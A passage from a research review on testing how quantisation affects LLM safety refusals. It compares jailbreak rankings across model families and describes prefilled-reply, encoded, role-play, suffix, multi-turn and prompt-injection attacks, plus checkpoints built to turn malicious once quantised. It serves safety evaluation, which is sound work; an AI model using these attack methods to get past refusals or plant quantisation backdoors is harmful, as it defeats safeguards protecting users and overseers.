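Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, compared 32 open-weight models with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters, which they grouped into thirteen families. They ran every model in vLLM on about 22,000 harmful prompts from five public sets, two of which include 56 ready-made jailbreak techniques. They also added text that imitates a model reasoning towards a harmful answer, in a milder and a stronger version, either at the end of the user's prompt or at the start of the model's reply. A safety classifier labelled each reply nine times, and the majority label counted.

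The three safest families were GPT-OSS, Qwen3-Next and Gemma 3, and the three most vulnerable were DeepSeek-R1-Distilled, Mistral-v0.3 and Seed-OSS. GPT-OSS-20B was the safest single model and outperformed others, including Seed-OSS-36B, by up to 55% on average.

This ranking is based on worst cases. For each model and prompt set, the team took the highest ASR from any of the added texts, then averaged the five results. Text at the start of the reply raised the average ASR by 35 to 41 points, while text at the end of the prompt raised it by only 3 to 5, so the ranking mostly reflects how well a model recovers from a harmful opening in its own reply. Seed-OSS-36B's ASR rose from 0.6% to 96.5% under this attack, and the model might have ranked very differently if the attack had been left out.

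Sampling settings also differed, because each model ran with its developer's recommended settings. Seed-OSS ran at a temperature of 1.1 and the Qwen3-Next models at 0.6 or 0.7. This difference could explain some of the gap between families, but not Seed-OSS's jump, since its temperature was the same with and without the attack.

*aiXamine* offers a second ranking, produced at temperature 0 with different attacks. Its jailbreak score runs from 0 to 100 (higher is more robust) and averages three tests, which use manipulative wording, encoded requests and prompts that an attacker model keeps rewriting.

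| Family | About 1B | 3B to 4B | 8B to 12B | 27B or more |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5 | 54.5 | 98.6 | 98.8 | 99.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 53.5 | 49.2 | 49.7 | 48.0 |
| Llama 3.1 to 3.3 | 67.6 | 58.3 | 55.4 | 47.8 |

At the largest sizes Qwen3.5 leads the other two families by more than 50 points, but at about 1 billion parameters it is 13 points behind Llama. A tester who compared only the smallest models would get the order of Qwen and Llama wrong for every other size. The small Llama's higher score may not reflect better safety training, because a model can't comply with an encoded request that it can't decode.

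Gemma 3 is among the safest families in one ranking and level with Llama 3.3 70B in the other. The choice of attacks probably explains the difference, since a family's measured robustness depends on which attacks are run. In the individual results that Li, Zhen and colleagues report, one well-known role-play prompt succeeded against Gemma-3-27B every time. Encoded text raised the ASR of Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, another of their top models, more than fourfold. Across the models in *aiXamine*, the best and worst results for different categories of attack within a jailbreak test were 47 points apart on average.

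A model can also score high on jailbreak robustness by refusing more requests of every kind. *aiXamine* separately scores how well models answer harmless requests, and gives Qwen3.5-27B 79.6, Gemma-3-27B 94.6 and Llama 3.3 70B 94.0. Across all the models, the correlation between this score and jailbreak robustness was −0.39.

### What makes families differ

Model size explains little of the difference in robustness. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues concluded in *HarmBench* (2024), an early large comparison of attacks and models, that robustness depended more on the family than on size within a family. Li, Zhen and colleagues found no consistent trend with size, as larger models were more vulnerable in the GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and R1-distilled families but less vulnerable in Gemma. Very small models may be an exception, since Qwen3.5's score in *aiXamine* rises from 62.8 at 2 billion parameters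 to 98.6 at 4 billion.

Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat model, seems to matter much more. Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 have the same size and design, and Alibaba released them three months apart. On one prompt set, the older model's ASR was 35.0% and the newer one's was 15.2% with the stronger text at the start of the reply. With that text in the prompt, the figures were 16.8% and 2.0%.

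A developer's newer model can also be less robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor. In *aiXamine*, Gemma 2 27B scored 67.0 on jailbreaks, Gemma 3 27B scored 48.0 and Gemma 4 31B scored 73.6. A tester who assumed that Gemma 3 would match Gemma 2 would have overestimated its score by 19 points.

Distillation trains a smaller model on a larger one's output. DeepSeek made its distilled models by training Qwen and Llama models on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1. Li, Zhen and colleagues compared the 70-billion-parameter Llama version with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which they list as its starting point. With added text in the prompt, ASR on 520 plain harmful requests was 7.9% for the Instruct model and 58.6% for the distilled one. They conclude that distillation systematically weakens safety, but their figures are more mixed. On a different prompt set, the distilled version of Qwen3-8B had a lower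 ASR than Qwen3-8B itself when the stronger added text was in the prompt (9.0% against 16.1%) and about the same ASR when it was in the reply. Some of the other distilled models started from base checkpoints without chat training, so they had no learned refusals for distillation to weaken.

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and some let the user turn this off. With reasoning on, GPT-OSS-120B had an ASR of 0% on the 520 plain requests, even when the team added the stronger text to its reply. With reasoning off, its ASR was 35.2%. When the team added no text, Qwen3-32B had a higher ASR with reasoning on. On one of the two prompt sets that include jailbreak techniques, its ASR was 21.9% with reasoning and 7.0% without. But the team counted a response as harmful if either the chain of thought or the answer was harmful, and only 13.3% of the answers were. The measured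 effect of reasoning therefore depends on whether the judge reads the chain of thought.

None of this isolates the effect of safety data, which few developers describe in enough detail to compare. Li, Zhen and colleagues suggest that the gaps between families reflect how much each company invests in safety research. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it.

### Do attacks carry over from one family to another?

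Some attacks search automatically for a suffix, a string of odd-looking tokens that makes a particular model comply. If the suffix also works on other models, results from one family provide some evidence about the others.

Suffix attacks tuned on one model often work on others, though how often depends on the target. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) tested suffix attacks tuned on 20 source models against five targets. Mistral-7B complied with 36% of the transferred attacks. In a smaller test with attacks from five sources, the average compliance rate across the five targets was 5.3%, and Mistral-7B was again well above average at 11.8%.

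Wertheizer and colleagues also checked whether attacks transfer better between models that represent prompts in similar ways internally. The rank correlation between similarity and transfer was 0.91 within groups of related models but −0.34 between groups. Three other measures of similarity also gave positive correlations within groups and negative ones between them. So similarity may help to predict whether an attack on one Llama model will work on another Llama, but these results don't support using it to predict whether the attack will work on a Qwen model.

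How often suffixes transfer between two models also depends on the direction. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four models. Suffixes tuned on Llama-3.2-1B worked on Qwen2.5-3B more often than the reverse. Qwen was also easier to break with suffixes tuned on it than Llama was with its own, so the asymmetry may mostly reflect Qwen's weaker robustness.

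The sharpest drop between families comes from a related kind of attack, prompt injection, which hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tuned injections on Qwen3-4B and tried them on other models:

| Target | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| Other Qwen3 models | 21.7% to 36.0% |
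| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.7% |
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% |

The targets outside the Qwen family are large commercial systems, so they differ from the Qwen models in general strength as well as family. Even when Hofer and colleagues tuned injections directly against GPT-5, only about 5% succeeded, so much of the drop would probably have occurred whichever model the attack came from.

Transferring an attack from one model family to others biases a comparison between them. If a tester tunes an attack on Llama and runs it on Llama, Qwen and Gemma, Llama's attack success rate (ASR) is inflated relative to the other two because the attack was tuned on it. It is fairer to tune the attack separately on each family with the same number of attempts, or to use attacks that weren't tuned on any of them.

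### Do defences carry over?

The same training method can improve different model families, but its side effects may differ. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) retrained four models so that their internal representations of actions would follow human moral judgements more closely. ASR on HarmBench fell from 26.2% to 14.7% in Qwen3-8B and from 3.3% to 1.3% in gpt-oss-20b. On XSTest, which rewards both refusing unsafe requests and answering safe ones, the balanced score fell by 4.6 points in Qwen3-8B and rose by 34.6 points in gpt-oss-20b, which had refused harmless requests indiscriminately before retraining.

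Circuit Breakers, an older defence that disrupts a model's internal representations of harmful content, has side effects that vary more between models. When Wertheizer and colleagues applied it, 77% of Llama-3-8B's replies to harmless prompts became gibberish, compared with 22% of Mistral-7B's. Their own method cut the success rate of transferred attacks to 1.1% or less in all five models, but on a test of over-refusal it raised Vicuna's refusal rate by 12.8 points and lowered Mistral's by 8.0 points.

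In both studies the researchers retrained each model separately, and Wertheizer and colleagues also chose some settings model by model. The results support trying the same method on a new family, but they don't show that settings tuned on one family will work unchanged on another.

### When two names are not two families

Testing a second family adds most when it has little in common with the first beyond being a chat model. Model names are a poor guide to this. Li, Zhen and colleagues list thirteen families from nine developers, because three are generations of Qwen, two are GLM and two are from Mistral AI. The DeepSeek-R1-Distilled models use Qwen and Llama weights, which leaves eight separate lineages.

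Fine-tunes of one base model, published under different names, are the most common case. Li, Teng and colleagues examined layer by layer how 23 models represent moral categories, and found that the base, chat and safety-classifier versions within a lineage generally followed similar patterns. If quantisation damages something these versions share, their results will tend to agree, so testing a second version adds less evidence than it seems to.

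Models built on the same base can still respond differently to the same attack, though. *Snare* (2026) reports that suffixes tuned on a base model almost never worked on the same model with a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra trained weights), and that transfer in the other direction was also near zero. A fine-tune therefore needs its own test, but it shouldn't count as an independent family.

Two models can also be related through their training text. DeepSeek's Llama and Qwen students have different weights but learned from the same teacher. In *aiXamine*, two of them scored very low on language tasks with deliberately altered wording. The 8-billion-parameter Llama student scored 2.6, compared with 56.9 for Llama-3.1-8B, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 7.9. A third student, based on Qwen3-8B, scored 65.6, so the shared teacher can't be the whole explanation. These scores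 measure accuracy on ordinary tasks, not resistance to jailbreaks. The Llama student's drop in jailbreak resistance was much smaller, from 55.4 to 43.9.

The same concern applies if two developers train on synthetic replies from one commercial model, because both developers' models may pick up its style of refusal. Outsiders usually can't check this, so a tester can record what each developer discloses and treat the count of independent families as an upper limit.

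### A procedure for choosing

1. Define the group of models that the result should cover, such as chat models that run on a laptop, and list the candidates.
2. For each candidate, record the developer, the checkpoint that its weights came from and any model whose output it learned from. Keep one main model per lineage.
3. Choose similar sizes across families. Add a second size in one or two of them to see whether size changes the result.
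4. Record release dates and choose generations that people still run. Don't reuse a result from an earlier generation.
5. Treat a model with reasoning on and the same model with reasoning off as two models. Use the same mode for the original and its builds, and decide in advance whether harmful thoughts count.
6. Run the 16-bit originals first, and include at least one robust family and one vulnerable one, so that ASR has room to rise in one and fall in the other.
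7. Fix the list before testing any quantised build, and report every family dropped afterwards, with the reason.

This is how the procedure might sort six candidates, using jailbreak scores from *aiXamine*.

| Candidate | Developer | Weights from | Score | Use |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Alibaba | Qwen | 98.8 | Robust baseline |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Alibaba | Qwen | 98.6 | Check on size |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta | Llama | 55.4 | Vulnerable baseline |
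| R1-distilled Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek | Llama | 43.9 | Check on distillation |
| Gemma-3-12B | Google | Gemma | 49.7 | Vulnerable baseline |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | gpt-oss | 87.7 | Separate result, as it has no 16-bit original |

The six candidates represent four lineages, and only three of those allow a comparison between a 16-bit original and a 4-bit build.

### How many families are enough

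Suppose a tester finds no shift in any family. Some untested families may still shift, and a short calculation puts a limit on how many. If a share p of all families would shift, the chance that none of k randomly chosen families does is

(1 − p)ᵏ

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Independent families tested, none with a shift | Share of families that could still shift |
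|---:|---:|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 13 | 21% |
| 29 | 10% |

The number k counts lineages, not models. The six candidates above provide only three usable lineages, so the limit is 63%, rather than the 39% that six lineages would give. Prasad and Pal's six families are the most in any of the quantisation audits, and even six clean results would be consistent with more than a third of families shifting.

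The formula assumes that the tester draws families at random and independently from a large population, and that every test detects any real shift. If each test detects only 80% of real shifts, the limit for six families rises from 39% to 49%. The limit is lower when the population is small. If only 20 families exist and a random 10 of them show no shift, at most 3 of the 20 (15%) could still shift at the same confidence level.

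The 63% figure is not a real confidence limit for a hand-picked set of three families, because it assumes they were drawn at random. Testers choose popular models with ready-made builds, which tend to come from large developers. If quantisation affects those developers' models less than others, the true share of families that shift could exceed 63%. If a tester deliberately includes the families most likely to shift, 63% may be too high.

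The calculation is still a useful benchmark because it shows how little a few clean results would establish, even with ideal sampling. It also shows that adding families helps more when the sample is small. Going from three families to six lowers the limit by 24 points, while going from ten to thirteen lowers it by only 5.

A positive result needs no such calculation, because one family with a well-measured shift disproves the claim that a format never changes refusal, however the tester chose that family. An organisation that plans to run only four families doesn't need the calculation either, because it can test all four and leave no untested family to estimate.

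## Choosing and checking the quantised builds

After choosing the families, the tester chooses which quantised files to run for each one. Widely downloaded files come first, because the result needs to cover them. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) reports that Ollama's library shows over 81 million downloads for one Llama 3.2 repository. Anyone who downloads Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B or Qwen2.5-7B from that library without naming a format gets a Q4_K_M build.

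Popular files alone don't make a good comparison. This set would suit a family with a 16-bit original:

| Engine | Build | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | 16-bit GGUF | Baseline |
| llama.cpp | Q8_0 | 8-bit null |
| llama.cpp | Most-downloaded Q4_K_M | The build that people run |
| llama.cpp | Q4_K_M made by the tester | Check on the builder |
| vLLM | 16-bit original | Baseline |
| vLLM | GPTQ INT8 | 8-bit null |
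| vLLM | AWQ INT4 | Common 4-bit format |
| vLLM | GPTQ INT4 | Common 4-bit format |

Each engine has its own baseline and null. In vLLM, a weight-only INT8 build is probably a better null than FP8, which often rounds activations as well. A tester who can't test eight files per family can limit the second Q4_K_M build to one or two families.

### Two builds with the same label

Singh and colleagues asked quantised models to define 429 rare English words. They also compared Ollama's builds of Llama-3.2-1B with those from Unsloth, another publisher of quantised models.

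| Llama-3.2-1B | Ollama | Unsloth |
|---|---:|---:|
| Words defined correctly at 16 bits | 82.1% | 84.4% |
| Relative change at Q4_K_M | +1.7% | −5.0% |
| Relative change at Q2_K | −61.1% | −43.6% |

On the vocabulary test, Unsloth's build lost more at Q4_K_M and Ollama's lost more at Q2_K, so neither publisher is the safer choice at every level. The test covered only one model from two publishers and measured vocabulary, so it shows that the choice of publisher can matter, but not how much it would change a refusal rate.

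Some of the difference existed before quantisation. The two 16-bit files had the same perplexity (15.14), but only 63 of the 429 definitions they generated were identical, even with greedy decoding. Equal perplexity suggests that the weights are the same or nearly the same. Perplexity tests use plain text without a chat template, so different templates could explain the different definitions, although Singh and colleagues couldn't separate the possible causes. A tester can avoid the problem by sending every build the same tokens and comparing each builder's 4-bit file with the same builder's 16-bit file.

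The label also leaves out much of how a file was quantised. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tried to recreate published GGUF files from the information on their model cards. They used the publisher's 16-bit file, importance matrix and stated llama.cpp version. llama.cpp's standard Q4_K_M setting did not reproduce the published Q4_K_M file for any of the first four repositories they tried.

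In three of the four, all Qwen3.5 models, the publisher had changed the mixture of tensor types. It kept some tensors at 32 bits and raised others to 5, 6 or 8 bits, so between 75 and 100 tensors differed from the standard recipe. The same publisher had used a different mixture for an IBM Granite model, raising the precision of the attention tensors. When Liu and Tsai copied the type of every tensor from the published files, their Qwen3.5 and Granite builds matched exactly on an x86 machine.

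The fourth file, an older build of Qwen2.5-7B, never matched. The llama.cpp version used to make it compiles the quantisation code for the processor of the machine it runs on, and Liu and Tsai couldn't identify the publisher's setup. Such differences may matter little in practice. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, changing one compiler setting altered the file but moved perplexity only from 10.744 to 10.750, which could be noise. Nobody seems to have checked whether the change affects refusal.

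Calibration is also hard to repeat. Liu and Tsai recomputed the importance matrix for Qwen3.5-0.8B from the same text. Its values typically differed from the published ones by less than 0.01%, but this changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A tester who wants to reproduce a build therefore needs the matrix itself as well as the name of the text.

Builds from different publishers may also be identical. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) audited Ollama's library and found that its 2-bit Phi-3.5-mini file was byte-identical to two uploads on Hugging Face under unrelated names. A third upload had a different file hash but identical tensors. Counting these as four independent builds would make one result look like four that agree. Hashing each tensor, instead of the whole file, reveals such copies.

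### The build record

Publishers rarely give enough detail for a full record. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. None gave the compiler, processor type and floating-point settings used to produce its files, and only 19 model cards gave the llama.cpp version. The tester should record missing details as "unknown" instead of assuming the tool's default.

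| Item | What to write down | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Repository, revision and hash of the 16-bit checkpoint | A fine-tune or a later revision can have a similar name |
| File | Publisher, download date and hash | A publisher can replace a file without renaming it |
| Tool | Name, version, full command and compiler settings | Default recipes change between versions |
| Weights | Type of every tensor, group size and average bits per weight | The label doesn't fix the mixture |
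| Calibration | Text, number and length of samples, and hash of any importance matrix | The same text can give a different matrix |
| Unquantised layers | Names and precision | These can make up much of a small model |
| Activations | Precision, and whether the scales are fixed in advance | Some methods round more than the weights |
| Key-value cache | Precision of keys and of values in each run | The engine sets this, so it isn't in the file |
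| Chat template | Hash of the template in the file | A missing or altered template changes the prompt |

A GGUF file's header lists the type of each tensor, so the tester can fill in that row even when the model card is vague. The header may also show that the builder used an importance matrix. If it doesn't, the builder may still have used one, because llama.cpp has an option that hides this information.

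Testers can detect a misleading label by checking a build's average number of bits per weight. K-quants need rows that divide into blocks of 256 weights, but the rows in Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B are 896 weights long, so the quantiser uses 4-bit types for many of the model's tensors instead. Patodiya found that the builds of this model labelled Q2_K and Q3_K use 5.4 to 5.9 bits per weight, more than a typical Q4_K_M build. A tester who compared "2-bit" builds across model sizes would wrongly conclude that this small model tolerates 2-bit rounding well.

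File hashes matter because a name in an online library can later point to a different file. The publisher of one build that Patodiya tested in August 2026 replaced it before a follow-up check. Without a hash, a later tester could mistake the replacement for the original build and report a failed replication.

### Quantised key-value caches

An engine can quantise the key-value (KV) cache whatever the format of the weights. Xu and colleagues isolated this effect by leaving the weights at 16 bits and quantising only the cache. Their main measure is the share of the original's refusals that turn into compliance:

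flip rate = (prompts refused at 16 bits but answered with the quantised cache) / (prompts refused at 16 bits)

The table gives flip rates on 520 plain harmful requests.

| Model | Cache precision | Flip rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4-bit | 90.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 4-bit | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4-bit | 0.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2-bit | 58.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3-bit | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2-bit | 91.8% |

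A 4-bit cache barely affects Llama's refusals but removes most of Qwen's. Testing one family is therefore a poor way to predict how the setting affects another.

Even "8-bit cache" is too vague for a build record. In vLLM, the FP8 format E5M2 flipped 30.3% of Qwen's refusals, while the FP8 format E4M3 flipped 7.1%. E5M2 rounds more coarsely because it has one fewer fraction bit. A simulated cache with evenly spaced 8-bit values flipped only 0.2%.

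Xu and colleagues trace much of the damage to a few channels with very large values. When these channels share a step size with channels that matter for refusal, the large values make the step coarse for all of them. In a separate comparison, giving each group of 64 channels its own scale cut Gemma's flip rate at 2 bits from 92.0% to 2.7%. The same change hardly helped Qwen at 4 bits, but keeping the cache of its first two layers at 16 bits cut its flip rate from 90.3% to 1.9%.

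Many of Qwen's flipped replies may be nonsense rather than useful help with a harmful request. The model's perplexity had already risen about 1,800-fold with a 6-bit cache, and its score on an instruction-following test had fallen from 69.5% to 16.8%. Mistral's result is more worrying because its perplexity barely rose.

The flip rate also omits new refusals, where a model refuses requests it previously answered. With a 2-bit cache, Yi-1.5-9B answered 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused, while its refusal rate on safe requests rose from 2.0% to 85.2%. The model had largely lost the ability to distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones.

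The main comparison should therefore use a shared cache precision of 16 bits. If people commonly run the model with a quantised cache, the tester can add that as a separate condition, testing it first with 16-bit weights and then with the quantised ones.

### Catching a broken build

A broken build produces nonsense, gives output unrelated to the prompt or stops before answering. If the tester counts these outputs as ordinary results, the fault can look like a large change in safety.

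Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, found that a SmoothQuant build of Gemma-7B, with both weights and activations rounded to 8 bits, consistently produced invalid or irrelevant replies. Their results table still lists its ASR as 100% on a set of 939 harmful requests, up from 5.4% for the original model. SmoothQuant raised ASR by only 0.2 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.4 in Qwen2.5-7B, so its average effect would be 31.7 points with Gemma included and 0.3 without. They excluded the build from their later analyses and attributed the failure to sudden spikes in the activations of models with Gemma's type of feed-forward layer.

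Kaya also excluded a broken GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B that lost 9.3 nats per token. A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a loss of 9.3 nats makes each token about 11,000 times less probable on average. The default 4-bit build of the same model lost only 0.144 nats per token.

Patodiya's audit of 305 files in Ollama's library, all from models that can write code, gives some idea of how common such builds are. Seven files (2.3%) solved at most 6 of 164 programming tasks, even though higher-precision builds of the same models worked. All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit builds of models with at most 4 billion parameters.

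None of the five files that Patodiya rebuilt was corrupt, since each matched, tensor for tensor, a build made from the original weights without calibration. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, adding an importance matrix raised the score from 0 tasks to between 76 and 113 at three of the four failing levels. The 1.5-billion-parameter version worked with the same uncalibrated recipe. A failure at Q3_K_M may therefore be due to a missing importance matrix, and doesn't show that the model can't work at about 3 bits.

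A missing chat template can cause similar symptoms. Two community builds of deepseek-coder-6.7B came without one and solved 16 and 18 of the 164 tasks. With the model's own template, the same builds solved 98 and 101.

One of the seven failures was the library's Q2_K build of Llama-3.2-1B. Kadadekar's audit includes a Q2_K build of this model, and the keyword rule showed a much larger loss of refusals for it than the model judge did. If Kadadekar used the same file or a similar one, broken replies without a refusal phrase could explain part of that gap.

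Several quick checks can find broken builds before the safety test, though each misses some kinds of fault. The counts in the table come from Patodiya's audit.

| Check | What it found | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| File and tensor hashes | Copies of the same build | A recipe that never worked |
| Repeated phrases and replies that hit the length limit | 4 of 7 failures, plus 6 other builds | Fluent replies with no real answer |
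| Perplexity compared with the 16-bit model | All 5 failures measured | Template faults and losses of single skills |
| 15 easy programming tasks | All 7 failures | Partial damage and faults outside programming |

The second row misses builds that look normal at a glance. When asked for a short function, the Q3_K_M build of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B wrote a fluent introduction, the function's first line and a description, but no working code. It stopped well before the length limit.

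The five failed builds with measured perplexity had 27 to 5,700 times the perplexity of their 16-bit models, while 4-bit builds stayed within about 5%. Any cutoff from 10 to 25 times would have caught all five, but Patodiya chose that range after seeing the results. The Q3_K_M build made with an importance matrix fell between the two groups, with about six times the original's perplexity, and still solved 76 tasks.

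Different tests can also give conflicting results for the same build. In Al Hakim and colleagues' results, a GPTQ build of Llama-3.1-8B had its score on multiple-choice safety questions fall from 76.5% to 34.7%, although its ASR rose by no more than 1.3 points on two sets of harmful requests. The build was evidently damaged, but it still refused most of the requests. Including it with a note about the damage keeps both findings in the comparison.

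A tester can handle such cases more consistently by fixing the procedure in advance:

1. Run the checks on harmless prompts before looking at any refusal results, with the engine and template that the main test will use.
2. Set the cutoffs using the 16-bit and 8-bit builds. For example, require a build to solve at least 60% as many easy tasks as its 16-bit original.
3. Read about 20 replies from every build, including those that pass.
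4. If a build fails, check its template first, then rebuild it from the 16-bit checkpoint with the same recipe. If the rebuild works, the file was faulty. If it fails in the same way, try an importance matrix.
5. Leave broken builds out of the format averages but list them in the results. People who downloaded a popular one need to know.

Passing these checks means only that a build is fit for the safety test. Kaya found that likelihood didn't predict whether a build's refusals would change.

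### Checkpoints that turn harmful when quantised

The faults above are accidental, but someone can also design a checkpoint to behave well at 16 bits and badly once quantised. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with models that seemed normal at full precision and became malicious after ordinary rounding. *Mind the Gap*, the 2025 study that described the k-quant algorithm, extended the result to GGUF. Its quantised models wrote insecure code, inserted content of the attacker's choosing or refused harmless requests, while the full-precision versions appeared benign.

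Q-Misalign, an attack published in 2025, targets safety training directly. The full-precision model still refuses harmful requests, but its quantised copies are much easier to jailbreak.

Such a checkpoint would produce a large, repeatable shift in a comparison that looks like a format effect. The 8-bit null might not reveal it, because the attacker could have designed the change to appear only at 4 bits. Quantising the checkpoint oneself doesn't help either, since the problem is already in the 16-bit weights. For the same reason, Liu and Tsai say that exact rebuilding can't detect this attack. Honest quantisation of a poisoned checkpoint produces the poisoned build, so the rebuilt file matches the published one.

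Exact rebuilding helps against a publisher who starts from a clean checkpoint and alters the quantised file. Approximate comparison is weaker. Liu and Tsai's statistical test could detect random changes above a certain size but missed a deliberate edit to the token embeddings.

For a study of formats, the safest source is the developer's own repository, with a hash to confirm that the checkpoint is the one the developer released. If a build's origin is unknown, a clean result for the 16-bit model doesn't show that the build is safe. The tester has to run the safety test on that exact file, and a pass covers only the behaviours tested, so a build that refuses every harmful request could still write insecure code.

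## Choosing attacks and scoring the replies

Once a build has passed the basic checks, the tester decides which attacks to run and how to label the replies. Either decision can change the result as much as quantisation does. In an experiment on Qwen3-4B, the gap between a 4-bit build and the original was 14 points under one way of labelling the replies and 35 points when the same replies were labelled another way.

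### Five kinds of attack

| Attack | What the tester sends | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | The harmful request, unchanged | Whether the model refuses when the harm is plain |
| Written jailbreak | The request inside a story, a role or a code | Whether the model recognises the request in an unfamiliar form |
| Optimised suffix | The request plus tokens that a search program chose | How easily someone with the weights can find a weakness in them |
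| Prefilled reply | The request plus the opening of a compliant reply | Whether the model stops once an answer has begun |
| Multi-turn attack | A conversation that leads up to the request or continues after a refusal | Whether refusal holds up under context and pressure |

Direct requests and written jailbreaks are the easiest to use in a quantisation test because every build can receive the same text. With a robust model, direct requests mainly show lost refusals, while jailbreaks that work about half the time can show a change in either direction.

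Prefilling is an artificial test for a downloaded model, since anyone who has the weights can remove the safety training directly, as Kaya points out. It is still useful because refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of a reply, so damage to refusal may be easiest to detect there.

The choice of attack can determine which model appears to change after quantisation. When Kaya prefilled eight tokens of a compliant reply, the default 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content 6.2 points more often than the original, while Llama-3.2-3B's rate didn't change. With jailbreak prompts and no prefill, only Llama changed significantly, and it complied less often. The two tests also used different requests, so the prefill may not be the only reason the results differ.

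### Resistance to one attack is a poor guide to another

In *aiXamine*'s jailbreak tests, a model's scores in its best and worst categories differ by 47 points on average. The average gap is only 16.8 points in the safety alignment tests, which mostly use plain harmful prompts. A model's score against role-play prompts is therefore a poor estimate of its score against encoded ones.

The gap between the best and worst categories is limited evidence, because chance alone would produce one even in a model that resisted every attack equally well. Some attacks may also be harder for every model to resist, so scores would differ across categories but the ranking of models could stay the same.

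Banterhearts' *Technical Report 139* (2026), a study of multi-turn attacks, suggests that the ranking can change too. It covers 10,600 conversations with four models at six GGUF precision levels, but it is self-published, names no individual authors, and has no human labels or 16-bit baseline. At Q8_0, Qwen2.5-1.5B looked safer than Llama-3.2-3B on direct requests, refusing 98% of them compared with Llama's 74%. But in the seven styles of attack that used a conversation, Qwen complied 49% of the time on average and Llama 3%. One style, which distracts the model with a fictional setting, succeeded against Qwen 98% of the time.

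The table gives average ASR across all eight styles, including direct requests.

| Model | Q8_0 | Q4_K_M | Q2_K |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.8% | 5.8% | 61.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.8% | 3.3% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43.3% | 55.5% | 83.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.5% | 26.3% | 44.0% |

These figures come from a keyword rule, which is less reliable for the low-precision builds. Its labels matched a model judge's on 81.5% of replies at Q8_0 but only 54.4% at Q2_K. The jump for Llama-3.2-1B may also include broken replies, because Patodiya found that the model's Q2_K build in Ollama's library hardly worked.

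In a second experiment, Banterhearts followed each refusal with up to eight attempts to get the model to comply. Llama-3.2-1B complied after 8 of its 47 refusals at Q8_0 and 34 of its 46 at Q4_K_M. This would be important, since Q4_K_M changed little in other audits. But the keyword rule and the judge agreed on only 43% of the Q8_0 replies and 33% of the Q4_K_M ones, so the result needs human labels before anyone relies on it. For three of the four models, the slopes Banterhearts fitted for this experiment also have the opposite sign to its own table of results.

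Banterhearts found no significant evidence that quantisation affects multi-turn attacks more than direct requests overall (p = 0.70).

### Attacks tuned on the original or on the build

An optimised suffix depends on the exact weights that the search program used. Chouldechova and colleagues use the term transfer attack for one that an attacker constructs on one system and runs on another. Quantisation changes the weights, so a suffix tuned on the original becomes a transfer attack when the tester runs it on a build. This invented example shows the effect:

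| Suffix tuned on | ASR on the original | ASR on the 4-bit build |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 40% | 28% |
| 4-bit build | 27% | 41% |

A tester who tunes the suffix only on the original would report that the build is 12 points safer, while one who tunes it only on the build would report that the build is 14 points less safe. When each version is attacked with the suffix tuned on it, the attack success rates are 40% and 41%, so the two are about equally vulnerable.

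*HarmLevelBench* (2024) took attacks that had worked on the original Vicuna 13B and ran them on its AWQ and GPTQ builds. Manual attacks worked about as well on these builds as on the original, while more complex ones worked less well. *HarmLevelBench* treats this as a sign that quantised models are more robust. It could also mean that the complex attacks depended on details of the original's weights. Manual attacks don't rely on such details, which would explain why they carried over.

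The problem is older than chat models. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) found that adversarial inputs transferred very poorly between full-precision networks and their quantised versions, and between versions with different bit widths. One proposed reason is that the gradients used to search for such inputs point in different directions in each version.

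As with families, a fair test tunes the suffix separately on each version, using the same requests and number of search steps. The same applies when an attacker model keeps rewriting a prompt in response to the target's replies. If the tester can tune only on the original, the quantised build's ASR is best read as a lower limit on what an attacker who has the build could achieve.

### *Jagged Robustness*

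In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) compared Qwen3-4B in bf16 with INT8, AWQ and INT4 builds. They used 300 prompts from each of four benchmarks and labelled the replies with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Benchmark | A higher score means | bf16 | INT8 | AWQ | INT4 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SORRY-Bench | More harmful requests fulfilled | 14.67% | 13.33% | 11.00% | 19.00% |
| DeceptionBench | More deceptive replies | 42.67% | 47.00% | 45.33% | 53.67% |
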